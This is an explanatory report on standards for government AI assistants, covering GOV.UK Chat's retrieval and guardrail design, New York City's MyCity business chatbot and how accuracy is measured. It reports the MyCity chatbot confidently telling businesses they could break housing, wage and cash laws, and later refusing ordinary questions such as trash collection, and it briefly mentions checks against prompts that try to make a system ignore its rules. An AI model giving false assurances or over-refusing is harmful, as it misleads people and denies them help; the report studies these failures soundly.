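# Standards for Government AI Assistants That Answer the Public

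## What is a government AI assistant, and why hold it to its own standard?

A government AI assistant is an AI system that a public body provides to answer the public's questions in ordinary language. Someone types a question about tax, benefits, housing or a licence, and the assistant writes a reply from official material, usually with links to its sources. Early versions matched keywords against a fixed list. Newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to write fluent answers. Governments usually buy that model from a private developer.

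The UK launched GOV.UK Chat in the phone app of its national website, GOV.UK, in May 2026. By then, a quiet release in March had brought in more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and benefits, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) by the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK. The US followed in September with America.gov, which draws on more than 29,000 official sources. It only gives information for now, but Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026) reported plans to add applications and renewals from 2027. Singapore was testing an assistant in August that does not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). New York City's MyCity chatbot, for business owners, became the best-known failure.

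Officials also use AI in their own work, which raises different problems. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates one such tool, which staff at the British department tried from December 2024 to March 2025. Civil servants using a tool like this can question its output and discard it before anything reaches the public. A government assistant answers the public directly, without an official reviewing its output first.

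People also ask commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT about government. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) defines "citizen queries" as questions about government policies and services that relate to the asker's own circumstances. It provides 22,066 of them, with answers taken from GOV.UK, for testing general-purpose models. A commercial chatbot may well answer such a question correctly, but no public body chose its sources or endorsed its reply.

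### From a question to a reply

Someone might ask a government assistant, "Do I need a licence to sell food from a van?" The answer depends mostly on where and when the van trades. Scotland has its own system. In England and Wales, a trader "may need" a licence and should ask the local council, which can refuse one or grant fewer days than the trader wanted, according to GOV.UK's page *Street trading licence (England and Wales)*. Trading without a licence can bring a fine of up to £1,000. In southern England, Hart District Council's *Street trading* page lists a street trading consent, registration as a food business, a food safety certificate and, for hot food or drink sold between 11pm and 5am, a premises licence.

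GOV.UK Chat is a good example of how software handles a question like this, because much of its design is public. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service, describes the main parts. A transparency record published in October 2025 by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, gives figures for the version then in testing.

Before anyone asks a question, software filters GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages, removing types of document that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot. It then splits the remaining documents, about 100,000, at their headings into roughly 700,000 short passages. A second AI model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a computer can compare meanings by comparing numbers. The index is updated whenever a department publishes or changes a page.

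So the assistant should rarely work from a stale copy. A more likely problem is an official page that was wrong from the start or that its owners never updated. For example, a guide for mobile caterers on the website of Bromley Council, in London, says extra licensing laws apply to anyone supplying hot food or drink "between 11:00 and 17:00". Schedule 2 to the Licensing Act 2003, *Provision of late night refreshment*, sets those hours at 11pm to 5am. Someone seems to have made a mistake converting them to the 24-hour clock. GOV.UK Chat does not read council websites, so it cannot pick up this error. An assistant that did read the guide could tell a lunchtime burger seller to ask about a licence that only night traders need, and fail to warn a midnight kebab seller, while linking to an official source each time.

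**Sorting the question.** Simple pattern checks first look for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and reject the question if they find one. Another check looks for attempts to trick the system into ignoring its rules. Then the LLM sorts the question by type, for instance a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, and picks a way of responding from a fixed set. The van question could plausibly be sorted in two ways. "Do I need a licence" is a question about a rule, but "I" makes it personal. If the LLM treated it as a request for advice, it would send the user elsewhere even though a suitable page was available.

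The next step, **retrieval**, finds official pages relevant to the question and passes them to the model. GOV.UK Chat searches by meaning, so "van" can match a page that mentions only street trading. It then re-ranks the results, giving more weight to current and authoritative types of document. Every later step depends on retrieval, which can go wrong without an obvious sign. A search for "licence" and "van" could return pages about driving licences. A trader in Fife, Scotland, could get the page for England and Wales, even though Fife uses a different form. Fife Council's *Apply for a Street Traders Licence* lists £76 for one year plus £108 for a food safety certificate for each vehicle.

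The assistant may also be unable to reach the page that matters most. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, written for the 2025 test, rules out searching external sites, including those of the councils that license food vans. The best available reply to this question is therefore partly a referral, meaning that the assistant sends the user to a person or an official page instead of answering. The licence page on GOV.UK has a postcode box that leads to the right council. An assistant that summarises the page's text without asking where the van will stand leaves out its most useful feature.

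Retrieval can also fail on much easier questions. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk reviewed logs from a system connected to all of GOV.UK's content. In one exchange, a user asked for the State Pension age, and the system replied that it had no specific information and pointed to a page where the user could check.

**Writing the answer.** The model now receives the question, the passages and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and users normally never see. GOV.UK Chat's instructions are to use only GOV.UK guidance, write in GOV.UK style, cite the content used, and give a partial answer where the guidance does not cover the whole question. Most of the code is public, but some configuration files are in a private repository, according to its technical documentation, *govuk-chat*.

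The instructions are meant to produce a grounded answer, one in which the retrieved official text supports every claim. This is a good aim, but an answer can meet it and still mislead. "You need a licence from your council to trade in the street" is close to the source, which says "may need". The page also mentions that people with a pedlar's certificate might be exempt. Omitting that line doesn't matter to a van owner, because pedlars trade on foot, but omitting the rule about hot food after 11pm matters a great deal to one who works outside nightclubs. Public Sector Network's trade publication *AI is exposing the organisation* makes the general point that an answer can state a rule correctly and still be unsafe to act on because it omits an exception or threshold that changes the rule's meaning. This is probably the hardest error for a user to catch, since nothing in the reply is false.

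**Checking the answer.** Before the user sees the draft answer, it passes through a guardrail, a filter or instruction that blocks, redirects or rewrites certain questions or answers. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes this one as another call to an LLM, which compares the draft with a list of rules (no personal data, no advice on anything illegal, no political rhetoric) and returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the draft broke. The developers added it in 2024, after testers trying to break the system found problems that better instructions did not seem able to fix. Their design note, *Output guardrails* (2024), already warns of false positives, harmless answers that the filter blocks by mistake. For example, if the van owner asks what happens if she trades without a licence, she should be told that she could be fined up to £1,000, but a badly written rule about illegal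 activity could block that answer.

The user sees a short reply on her phone, with links to the pages that the model used and a reminder to check them. Reading those pages can help her catch some errors, such as a "may" that the reply changed to "must", but it won't show her a relevant page that retrieval missed.

### Information, advice and decision

The van question also shows three things that a public body might do for someone. It gives *information* when it states a general rule, such as that street traders may need a licence and the council can tell them whether they do. It gives *advice* when it applies the rule to one person's case, for example by telling them that they need consent, registration and a premises licence because they will be selling burgers from a lay-by in Hart until midnight. It makes a *decision* when it settles that person's rights or duties, as when the council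 grants or refuses the licence.

An official decision comes with procedures that a chatbot reply lacks. For example, when Chesterfield Borough Council intends to refuse a street trader's licence or change its terms, it must serve a notice that sets out its grounds, and the applicant then has seven days to ask in writing for a chance to respond, according to the council's *Street traders licence* page.

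GOV.UK Chat is meant to give only information, and the Government Digital Service wrote in its launch announcement that it "does not attempt to provide advice". The router has a category for requests for advice, and checks on the finished reply look for any advice that got through. Under the heading of appeals, DSIT records that the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them. That is true of the council's decision, but the van owner opened the app for help deciding whether to apply at all.

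Information is hard to separate from advice in a conversation. DSIT's own record describes the answers as "personalised". If a user types that she will sell hot food in Hart until midnight and asks whether she needs a licence, the assistant might reply that anyone selling hot food there between 11pm and 5am needs a premises licence. That is a general rule, but she will reasonably read it as a yes, because the software chose it based on her facts. The distinction is even harder to keep when the facts are unusual. Portugal's justice ministry launched a chatbot for simple legal questions in 2023, and Tech Monitor reports that it struggled when a BBC reporter asked whether someone under 18 but married could set up a company.

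Kowalczyk's first recommendation, after a review of 200 question-and-answer pairs, is that an assistant should ask clarifying questions before it tries to answer. For the van, that would mean asking where and at what hours. Each question makes the reply more accurate but also brings it closer to advice, so an assistant that never asks stays clear of advice but gives worse information.

### The case for a separate standard

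Any chatbot that answers legal or financial questions should be accurate. The argument for holding a government's own assistant to a higher standard rests on four features of the state, some of which support it better than others.

The state makes and enforces the rules that the assistant explains. If a commercial chatbot tells the van owner that she needs no licence, the council can fairly reply that it had nothing to do with the chatbot's advice. If the government's app told her so, one part of the state is fining her after another part reassured her. Governments also regulate the use of AI across society while deploying it to their own citizens, as *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a study of LLMs for Dutch public bodies, observes.

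A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks, but people who dislike a government assistant cannot go to a competitor. A business, for example, cannot change its licensing authority without moving. This is a weaker reason for a separate standard than it first looks, because the state has a monopoly on the rule and the licence but not on explanations of the rule, which people can get elsewhere.

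People tend to trust a tool on an official government site. In user testing reported in the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the crown logo signalled to people that the tool was trustworthy, and some believed its answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. The designers added a sequence of warnings that each new user has to step through. Even then, just under 80% of research participants understood that the answers could contain mistakes, and they were probably paying more attention than ordinary users would. The service had already judged the tool against GOV.UK's reputation when it found that a 2023 trial fell short of the accuracy "demanded for a site like GOV.UK", as reported in its *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

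The last reason is that the state must treat people alike. Two van owners with the same facts should get the same answer, however well they write. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, studied a chatbot that Atlanta runs for non-emergency city requests such as potholes and missed rubbish collections. They read 144 survey comments and interviewed 16 people. The chatbot matched keywords, and whether a request succeeded depended heavily on how the resident phrased it. One resident had to report a sidewalk problem as a street problem before the system would open a case. An LLM handles loose phrasing far better, but the wording of a question still affects which pages retrieval finds. The Government Digital Service includes consistent answers among its six evaluation criteria for this sort of reason.

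Equal treatment can mean different answers in different places. Liverpool City Council's *Environmental health* page lists a street trading licence as the first step in setting up a mobile food business. Bradford Council's *Guidance on setting up a mobile food business* says that mobile food traders need only register and don't need a licence. The rules may differ, or Bradford's page, which is about food safety, may leave street trading to another page. An assistant that quoted Bradford's page to a trader in Liverpool would give the wrong answer, even though it was fluent and grounded in a council source.

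### The cost of a strict standard

Some people would rather governments waited before using AI assistants. When the Government Digital Service described its design work in 2024, Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council asked in the comments why anyone would risk credibility built up over years, and suggested waiting until the technology no longer made things up.

Waiting also harms the people who would have got a correct answer. UK adults spend an estimated 3 billion hours a year on government-related admin, or 56 hours each, according to a 2021 study that DSIT (2024) cites. No chatbot will save most of that time, but some of it goes on finding the right page or waiting in a phone queue. People who cannot get an official answer quickly can also now ask other AI tools. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and that three-quarters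 of online adults read AI-written search summaries at least sometimes. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the first report from its benchmark of AI chatbots *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. If a government assistant refuses the van question, the van owner may well ask one of those chatbots, whose reply may not be based on official guidance.

So the fair comparison is with what the person would have done otherwise. Ian Murray, then the UK minister for digital government, made a version of this argument when he told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context", as Public Sector Network reports. That may be true on average, but a good call handler who hears "food van" will ask whether it trades at night, and an average does not show which mistakes are the most serious.

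The counter-argument is persuasive against demanding perfection and against treating a refusal as safe and without drawbacks. It is much weaker against a standard that is strict where a wrong answer could lead to a fine or a lost benefit, and looser where the worst result is a wasted click. The Government Digital Service takes a middle position. Where guidance is thin, it prefers a partial answer that makes its limits clear, or no answer, to a misleading one. For the van, that would mean giving the general rule, a warning about late-night hot food if retrieval found it, and a link to the page with the postcode box.

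## What went wrong with New York City's business chatbot?

New York City launched a pilot chatbot for business owners in October 2023. Within six months, journalists had shown that owners who followed several of its answers would break the law. The city kept it running for almost two more years. The case is unusually well documented because reporters tested the chatbot repeatedly, officials defended it on the record, and city auditors later examined it.

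### The launch

Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot on 16 October 2023, together with a plan for responsible use of AI in city government, though the city's auditors date its launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and was part of MyCity, a project to put city services in a single online portal. In the press release *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages. The listed topics included compliance with regulations and ways to avoid fines, so the chatbot was meant to answer legal questions from the start.

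According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the event, Adams also said that a chatbot that searched the whole internet would pick up misinformation. He expected the city's chatbot to give correct answers because the city could restrict it to information it knew was accurate. But limiting the sources does not by itself ensure that the answers match them, because retrieval can still miss the right page and the model can still depart from what the page says.

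### The journalists' tests

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, published its tests of the chatbot on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, jointly with two local newsrooms, Documented and The City. Reporters typed in questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might ask and checked the replies against the rules. Because the chatbot did not always answer a question the same way, ten staff members separately asked whether buildings had to accept Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. All ten got the answer no, although one reporter had earlier got the correct answer, yes. Questions in other languages produced similar errors.

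The reporters also alerted Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, a free legal aid group. She tested the chatbot herself and found more false answers, including that it was legal to lock out a tenant. A week later, Reuters found that the chatbot gave the wrong minimum wage (Allen, 2024, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*). The table compares the main errors with the law as the journalists and Black described it.

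| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes. Turning someone away because of how they pay the rent is illegal, except in some small buildings that the owner or the owner's family also lives in. |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days. |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage. |
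| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law from 2020. |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour from 2024. |

All five errors understate a business's obligations. An owner who relied on one risked a penalty and might not have had a defence. Tenants could lose a home and waiters part of their pay, though they had probably never used the chatbot.

The Markup's tests do not give an error rate, because its reporters chose the questions and published no totals. A city spokesperson said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, which could well be true despite the errors the reporters found. The Markup also acknowledged that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on a wrong answer. But Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade group for the city's restaurants and bars, said a business owner had warned him about inaccuracies in the chatbot's answers.

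### "You can't stay in the lab forever"

The city left the chatbot up and changed the warnings around it. The page had carried a small note that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". In the new text, the city called the chatbot a "beta product", asked users to check every answer against the links, and told them not to treat replies as legal or professional advice. The model apparently was not given this warning. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

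Adams defended the decision at a press conference on 2 April, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2024). He argued that developers test a product as much as they can but find the remaining faults only once the public uses it, saying, "You can't stay in the lab forever." He accepted that such faults could be bad enough to justify taking a tool down, but did not think these were. Maria Torres-Springer, a deputy mayor, added that the city had for too long dealt with small businesses through enforcement and fines, and that owners badly wanted an easier way to get information.

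Another deputy mayor, Fabien Levy, objected that many of the test questions had nothing to do with small business. A reporter pointed out that a business owner may have tenants upstairs, and asked whether the rules on telling staff about schedule changes were relevant to small businesses. Adams agreed that they were.

Critics thought the city was experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that the approach was "reckless and irresponsible" (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Jevin West of the University of Washington said in the same report that people give government a different level of trust, so officials have to consider what happens to someone who follows the advice. Rigie had praised the city for trying, but he told Reuters that the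 chatbot defeated its purpose if owners had to check each answer with their lawyers.

The city's commissioner for small business services, Kevin Kim, had made much the same point weeks earlier. At a panel in March, he mentioned the Air Canada case, in which the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, and said, "That can't happen to government."

Adams was right that public use brings up questions no tester would think of. One user asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, and the chatbot said yes and suggested informing the customers. But testers could have anticipated questions about tips and cash, which are among the first things a new restaurant owner might ask about. Learning from the public also depends on users noticing and reporting errors, and someone who gets a confident wrong answer has little reason to do either. In July and August 2025,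 people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions, and only 70 respondents rated a reply.

### Did the repairs work?

At first, the city corrected only some of the chatbot's wrong answers. On 3 April 2024, five days after the first article, the chatbot was still wrongly suggesting that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, as Offenhartz reported. The next day it still gave the old minimum wage and said that shops could refuse cash. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, told Reuters that it expected to "significantly mitigate" the wrong answers as soon as the following week. On 5 April the magazine Entrepreneur found that the chatbot now answered some of the original questions correctly, but not those on cash or the minimum wage (Shibu, 2024, *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*). It also got a new question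 wrong, about a law on credit card surcharges that had taken effect that February.

Over the following months, the city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. That October, Alex Foard, an official from the technology office, told the city council that changes had reduced errors, but he could not say by how much, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). By January 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before typing anything.

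The best later evidence comes from the *Audit Report* (2025) on the whole MyCity project by the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog. By the time of the audit, the city had added articles from 311, its general information service, to the chatbot's sources, and the chatbot now often refused questions it should have answered. It replied that it had no information on subjects as ordinary as trash collection and business licences. In one week's log, the questions it failed to answer included who the current mayor was.

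Small changes in wording could determine whether someone got help. When the auditors asked about a "summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", they got nothing useful, but putting the words in the usual order got them a detailed answer. Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" changed the result. The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language. Atlanta's keyword chatbot had the same problem of equal treatment. New York's chatbot also refused to answer a question about putting out a restaurant's trash, then answered in detail when the auditors asked the same thing again.

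The technology office disputed the findings. In its formal reply, which the New York City Comptroller published with the audit, it said that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate week after week, that it had almost no hallucinations (false or invented answers), and that only about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors showed how much the first and last figures depended on what the office divided by:

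- The office had calculated accuracy from a count of recorded prompts that was smaller than the number of questions people asked. Using all the questions brought accuracy for August 2025 down to between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had also left out responses that it had itself marked as having "room for improvement".
- Of the 70 respondents who rated a reply, 50 were unhappy, or 71%. The same 50 people come to about 2.3% of the 2,200 questions, which is close to the office's figure.

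Neither feedback figure is a good measure of accuracy. The 71% comes from the few people who felt strongly enough to click, while the 2.25% counts everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied. More tellingly, the office's weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors had found one by asking a question twice. They also retried questions from the 2024 press coverage, but the examples they published are mostly refusals and inconsistencies, so it is unclear how many of the original legal errors the city fixed.

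### Closure and cost

The audit came out on 30 December 2025, at the end of Adams's term. In late January, reporters pressed his successor, Zohran Mamdani, on what he would cut given a $12 billion budget gap. He named the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable". A member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested cutting it to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the chatbot was gone, and a notice on its page said that the beta test had ended. Officials had told the auditors that they had no plans to move it out of beta.

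Press reports give two similar figures for the chatbot's cost, which may not measure the same thing. The technology office spent nearly $600,000 building the chatbot's foundations, according to Shibu, who cites ABC. Mamdani said that the chatbot "was costing the administration around half a million dollars", but did not say whether he meant per year or in total. If he meant per year, and usage in the summer of 2025 was typical, each question cost the city nearly $40.

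Nobody has published the chatbot's running costs. Matthew Fraser, then the city's chief technology officer, told the council in September 2024 that his staff maintained the chatbot and that the city paid for the vendor's licences (citymeetings.nyc, *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity*, 2024). The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the AI industry, told the council that the contract with Microsoft was not public either. The $100 million that the auditors criticised was for the whole MyCity project, most of which was unrelated to the chatbot.

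The city has since moved faster to regulate companies' chatbots than to oversee its own systems. A council law required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, but there was no sign of one that July, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). In October the administration proposed requiring companies with automated customer service to offer customers a person to talk to and to avoid repeatedly giving them irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The proposed rule targets businesses, so it apparently would not have covered MyCity.

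### What caused the errors

The city has never publicly explained the chatbot's errors. Neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered when Reuters asked what was causing them. Microsoft did say it was working with the city to keep answers "accurate and grounded on the city's official documentation", which suggests that some had not been.

The chatbot gave different answers to the same question. Its answers often lacked links, although the page told users to verify answers through the links. Its original material came from the city's business site, which may not have covered housing law in any depth.

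The $15 minimum wage was correct when the chatbot launched and became wrong in January 2024, and the surcharge law was also new, so out-of-date pages or an LLM trained on older text could explain both errors. Neither cause explains the wrong answer about cash, because the law on cash dated from 2020 and the city's consumer protection guidance stated it. Perhaps the guidance was not among the 2,000 pages, or retrieval missed it, or the model received it and wrote something else.

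Several of the errors may have occurred because retrieval found nothing relevant. When that happens, a model may fall back on what is generally true in the US, where landlords in many places can refuse vouchers. It may also present its failure to find a rule as proof that none exists. The chatbot said there were "no regulations" requiring businesses to accept cash, and Black got a similar reply about limits on rent. Testing this explanation would require a log of the passages the model received with each question, which neither the city nor Microsoft has offered.

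### Checks that would have caught them

Before launch, members of the city's small business commission tried out the new site, and Fraser said the business community had helped make sure it was right. But usability testing mainly shows whether people can find their way around a site. When the auditors asked for evidence of testing on the chatbot, they received a one-page summary from 2023, which lacked the detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

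An ordinary test would probably have exposed four of the five errors in the table. The city could have listed the rules that small businesses and landlords most often break, had agency lawyers write the correct answers, and compared the chatbot's replies with them. Asking each question ten times, with different wording and in several languages, would also have shown that the chatbot's answers were inconsistent. The Markup's staff did this for vouchers with no special access. Legal Services NYC and Rigie's trade group both found errors easily, and either could have tested the chatbot before launch.

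A second check could have blocked any reply containing a claim that no retrieved passage supported. It should have caught the answer that businesses were free to refuse cash, since no accurate city page could support that claim. The user would have got a refusal, which is less useful than the right answer but would not have led anyone to break the law.

No test before launch could have caught the chatbot's minimum wage error, because $15 was the right answer on launch day. Someone had to be responsible for updating the expected answer and rerunning the tests when the law changed.

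Los Angeles avoided much of this risk by closely curating the content its chatbots could draw on and not using LLMs, as its chief information officer, Ted Ross, told the Associated Press. Such chatbots cannot invent a rule, but they handle loosely worded questions badly. New York could have kept the LLM and still limited the harm by starting with a few hundred invited business owners and having staff read every reply. Officials would still have discovered errors such as the chatbot's answer about serving cheese bitten by a rat.

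## How accurate are government assistants?

New York's technology office and the city's auditors calculated different accuracy figures for the same chatbot because they counted different things. Every accuracy figure for a government assistant depends on which questions the testers ask and how they mark the replies.

### How testers measure accuracy

Test questions can come from real users or from the testers. Real questions show what people want to know and how they phrase it, but someone has to work out the right answer to each one. Writing questions from official pages, or having an LLM do it, is quicker, but then every question has a page that answers it neatly. Real people also ask questions that no single page clearly answers, such as whether a van parked on private land counts as street trading.

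Most question sets also consist of separate questions, not the conversations people have with assistants. GOV.UK Chat uses a person's earlier messages to interpret the next one. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guidance, advises users to clear their chats before changing the subject because this makes the answers more accurate. A test that starts a new chat for each question would miss errors caused by earlier messages.

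The testers then need a correct answer to each question, called a reference answer, to compare with the assistant's reply. For a government assistant, this normally comes from official text, so it can repeat mistakes in that text. If Bromley Council's page on mobile catering were the reference, a reply that repeated its wrong hours for hot food would pass. Reference answers also go out of date, as New York's $15 minimum wage did.

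Experts are slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use another LLM to grade an assistant's replies. Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) checked how closely two such graders agreed in *RADAR*, a World Bank study of how well AI tools describe and reach public services in 166 countries. Google's Gemini and a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek each scored the same 6,594 replies from 0 to 10. Their scores were within one point of each other on only 48% of the replies, and Gemini's were about 1.4 points higher on average. Yet when the scores were averaged by country, the two graders ranked the countries almost identically. An LLM grader can therefore be good at showing whether one version of an assistant beats another over thousands of replies, even if its score for any single reply is unreliable. It is much less suitable for deciding whether an assistant has passed a fixed mark such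 as 90%, because the result could depend on which grader the testers picked.

For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service uses both kinds of grader. LLMs and other automated checks compare each new version with sets of reference answers, and content designers and specialists from across government review real conversations. Automated monitoring of the live service also flags possible problems for staff to look at. The team set six criteria:

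- *Groundedness*: the reply strictly follows the GOV.UK text that retrieval found.
- *Relevance and answer rate*: the reply addresses the question, and the assistant correctly handles questions outside its scope.
- *Factual accuracy*: every fact in the reply matches a GOV.UK source.
- *Factual completeness*: the reply includes all the necessary details.
- *Reliability*: the assistant performs consistently and gives consistent answers.
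- *Reputational safety*: the developers have limited the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate AI-written content.

A reply can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. A reply to the food van owner that left out the rule on hot food after 11pm, for example, could be grounded and factually accurate but incomplete. Reliability alone is of little use, since an assistant can give ten people the same wrong answer, as New York's did on housing vouchers. The Government Digital Service required each change to improve results on at least one criterion without worsening any other.

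### GOV.UK Chat's pilots

GOV.UK Chat had two public pilots before its launch, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people asked a test version of the app 2,670 questions over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that were within the assistant's scope.

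GOV.UK Chat's accuracy across all topics rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. The Government Digital Service credits its data scientists and better underlying models. It did not report whether the questions and graders were the same both times, so part of the rise could come from changes to the test. It says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but gave no figures for those assistants.

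The 90% figure comes from a strict test, in which assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Answers that failed had often covered only part of the question, so they weren't necessarily false, and many were probably still useful. But the published figures don't distinguish harmless gaps from dangerous ones, or show results separately for topics such as tax and passports.

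Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that, according to DSIT, some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and the assistant could deal with up to half of the queries. If 50,000 callers a day used GOV.UK Chat instead, and 90% of its answers met the standard, about 5,000 callers would get an answer that didn't.

In the web pilot, GOV.UK Chat sometimes failed to answer questions because of how people had phrased them. The developers then had it ask clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only questions that it answered, then out of every 100 questions in scope, about 79 get a fully accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none. When people can phone for help instead, the flawed answers are more worrying than the missing ones, because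 users have no sign that anything is wrong.

The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence of accuracy. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, but the survey had only 45 responses. People who don't know the right answer are also less likely to notice a wrong one.

An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. The latest models at the time were more capable but slower, and the Government Digital Service chose accuracy over speed. Satisfaction went up when it simulated faster answers. The team could show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its guardrails, probably because the final check runs on the whole answer before the user sees any of it.

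### Outside tests of the live service

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, asked the live service a series of common tax questions in May 2026 and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

In one case, GOV.UK Chat gave a good answer to a user who had £5,000 of bank interest and asked whether they needed to file a tax return. It correctly replied that people must register if their savings income is over £10,000, and added that other factors could still require a return. It also explained how the tax authority, HMRC, collects tax from people who don't file one.

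GOV.UK Chat was plainly wrong when testers asked another question, whether capital gains tax, a tax on the increase in an asset's value, would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. It said that no capital gains tax would arise. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be tax to pay even though the owner received no money. The assistant may have retrieved a rule about gifts between husbands and wives, which are usually free of the tax, but nobody has published the passages it used. It also does not use HMRC's manuals, the detailed guidance that the authority writes for its own staff, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a later version of the article.

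A third answer was partly right. Pensioners whose total taxable income is over £35,000 have to pay back their winter fuel payment. Asked about someone with a pension of £33,000, GOV.UK Chat began with a confident "No". That is correct if the pension is the person's only income, but someone who also earned £2,500 a year from a part-time job would have to repay the money. The reply then suggested checking total income and linked to the right page, but LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

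LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was probably below 90%. It acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's, and it published no count of right and wrong answers. The test is more useful for showing how errors differ in seriousness. The answers about the house and the pension should both fail the Government Digital Service's strict standard, but the house answer could lead to an unexpected tax bill, while the pension answer only misleads people who have other income and don't read on.

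Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), citing The Times, reports that Dan Neidle, a tax expert, also found errors on capital gains tax and tax-free childcare. In the childcare exchange, someone earning £99,000 asked what would happen if their income rose by £1,000. GOV.UK Chat reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. But parents lose the support when they expect an adjusted net income (broadly, income after certain deductions) of more than £100,000, according to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*.

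The conclusion may have been correct. An income of exactly £100,000 is not over the limit, so a grader who checked only whether the person stayed eligible could have marked the answer as right. But a parent who believed there was no limit might accept another small rise and lose all the support. The developers had already added clarifying questions, so the assistant could have asked what other income the person had, but it apparently did not treat the request as ambiguous.

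### Larger tests of general-purpose models

No outside group has tested GOV.UK Chat on a scale close to that of the government's own testing. Researchers have tested commercial models instead. Their results show where the kinds of models governments buy tend to go wrong, but they don't measure the accuracy of any government assistant.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, from researchers at the Open Data Institute in London and NASA, measures what models know about UK government without looking anything up. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had an LLM write questions and reference answers from them, imitating the style of people who ask for advice on Reddit. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-answer pairs. The researchers tested eleven models on 7,355 questions, a third of the total, except for the four ChatGPT models, which got a sample of only 500.

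To mark a reply, a small LLM breaks it into separate claims and checks each one against the facts in the reference answer. The score combines two fractions. Precision (P) is the share of the reply's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, with a maximum of 1. The final score is their harmonic mean:

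$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer contains four facts and a reply makes five claims, three of them supported. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and the score is about 0.67. The formula weights every fact equally. A reply that gave nine of ten facts but left out the income limit for childcare would score about 0.95, though GOV.UK Chat's assessors ought to fail it.

Average scores for the eleven models ran from 0.75 to 0.87. Median scores were higher, above 0.9 for most models. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, so its typical answer was nearly perfect and a minority were very poor. This pattern is worrying for a public service because a person who has had several good answers has good reason to trust the next one.

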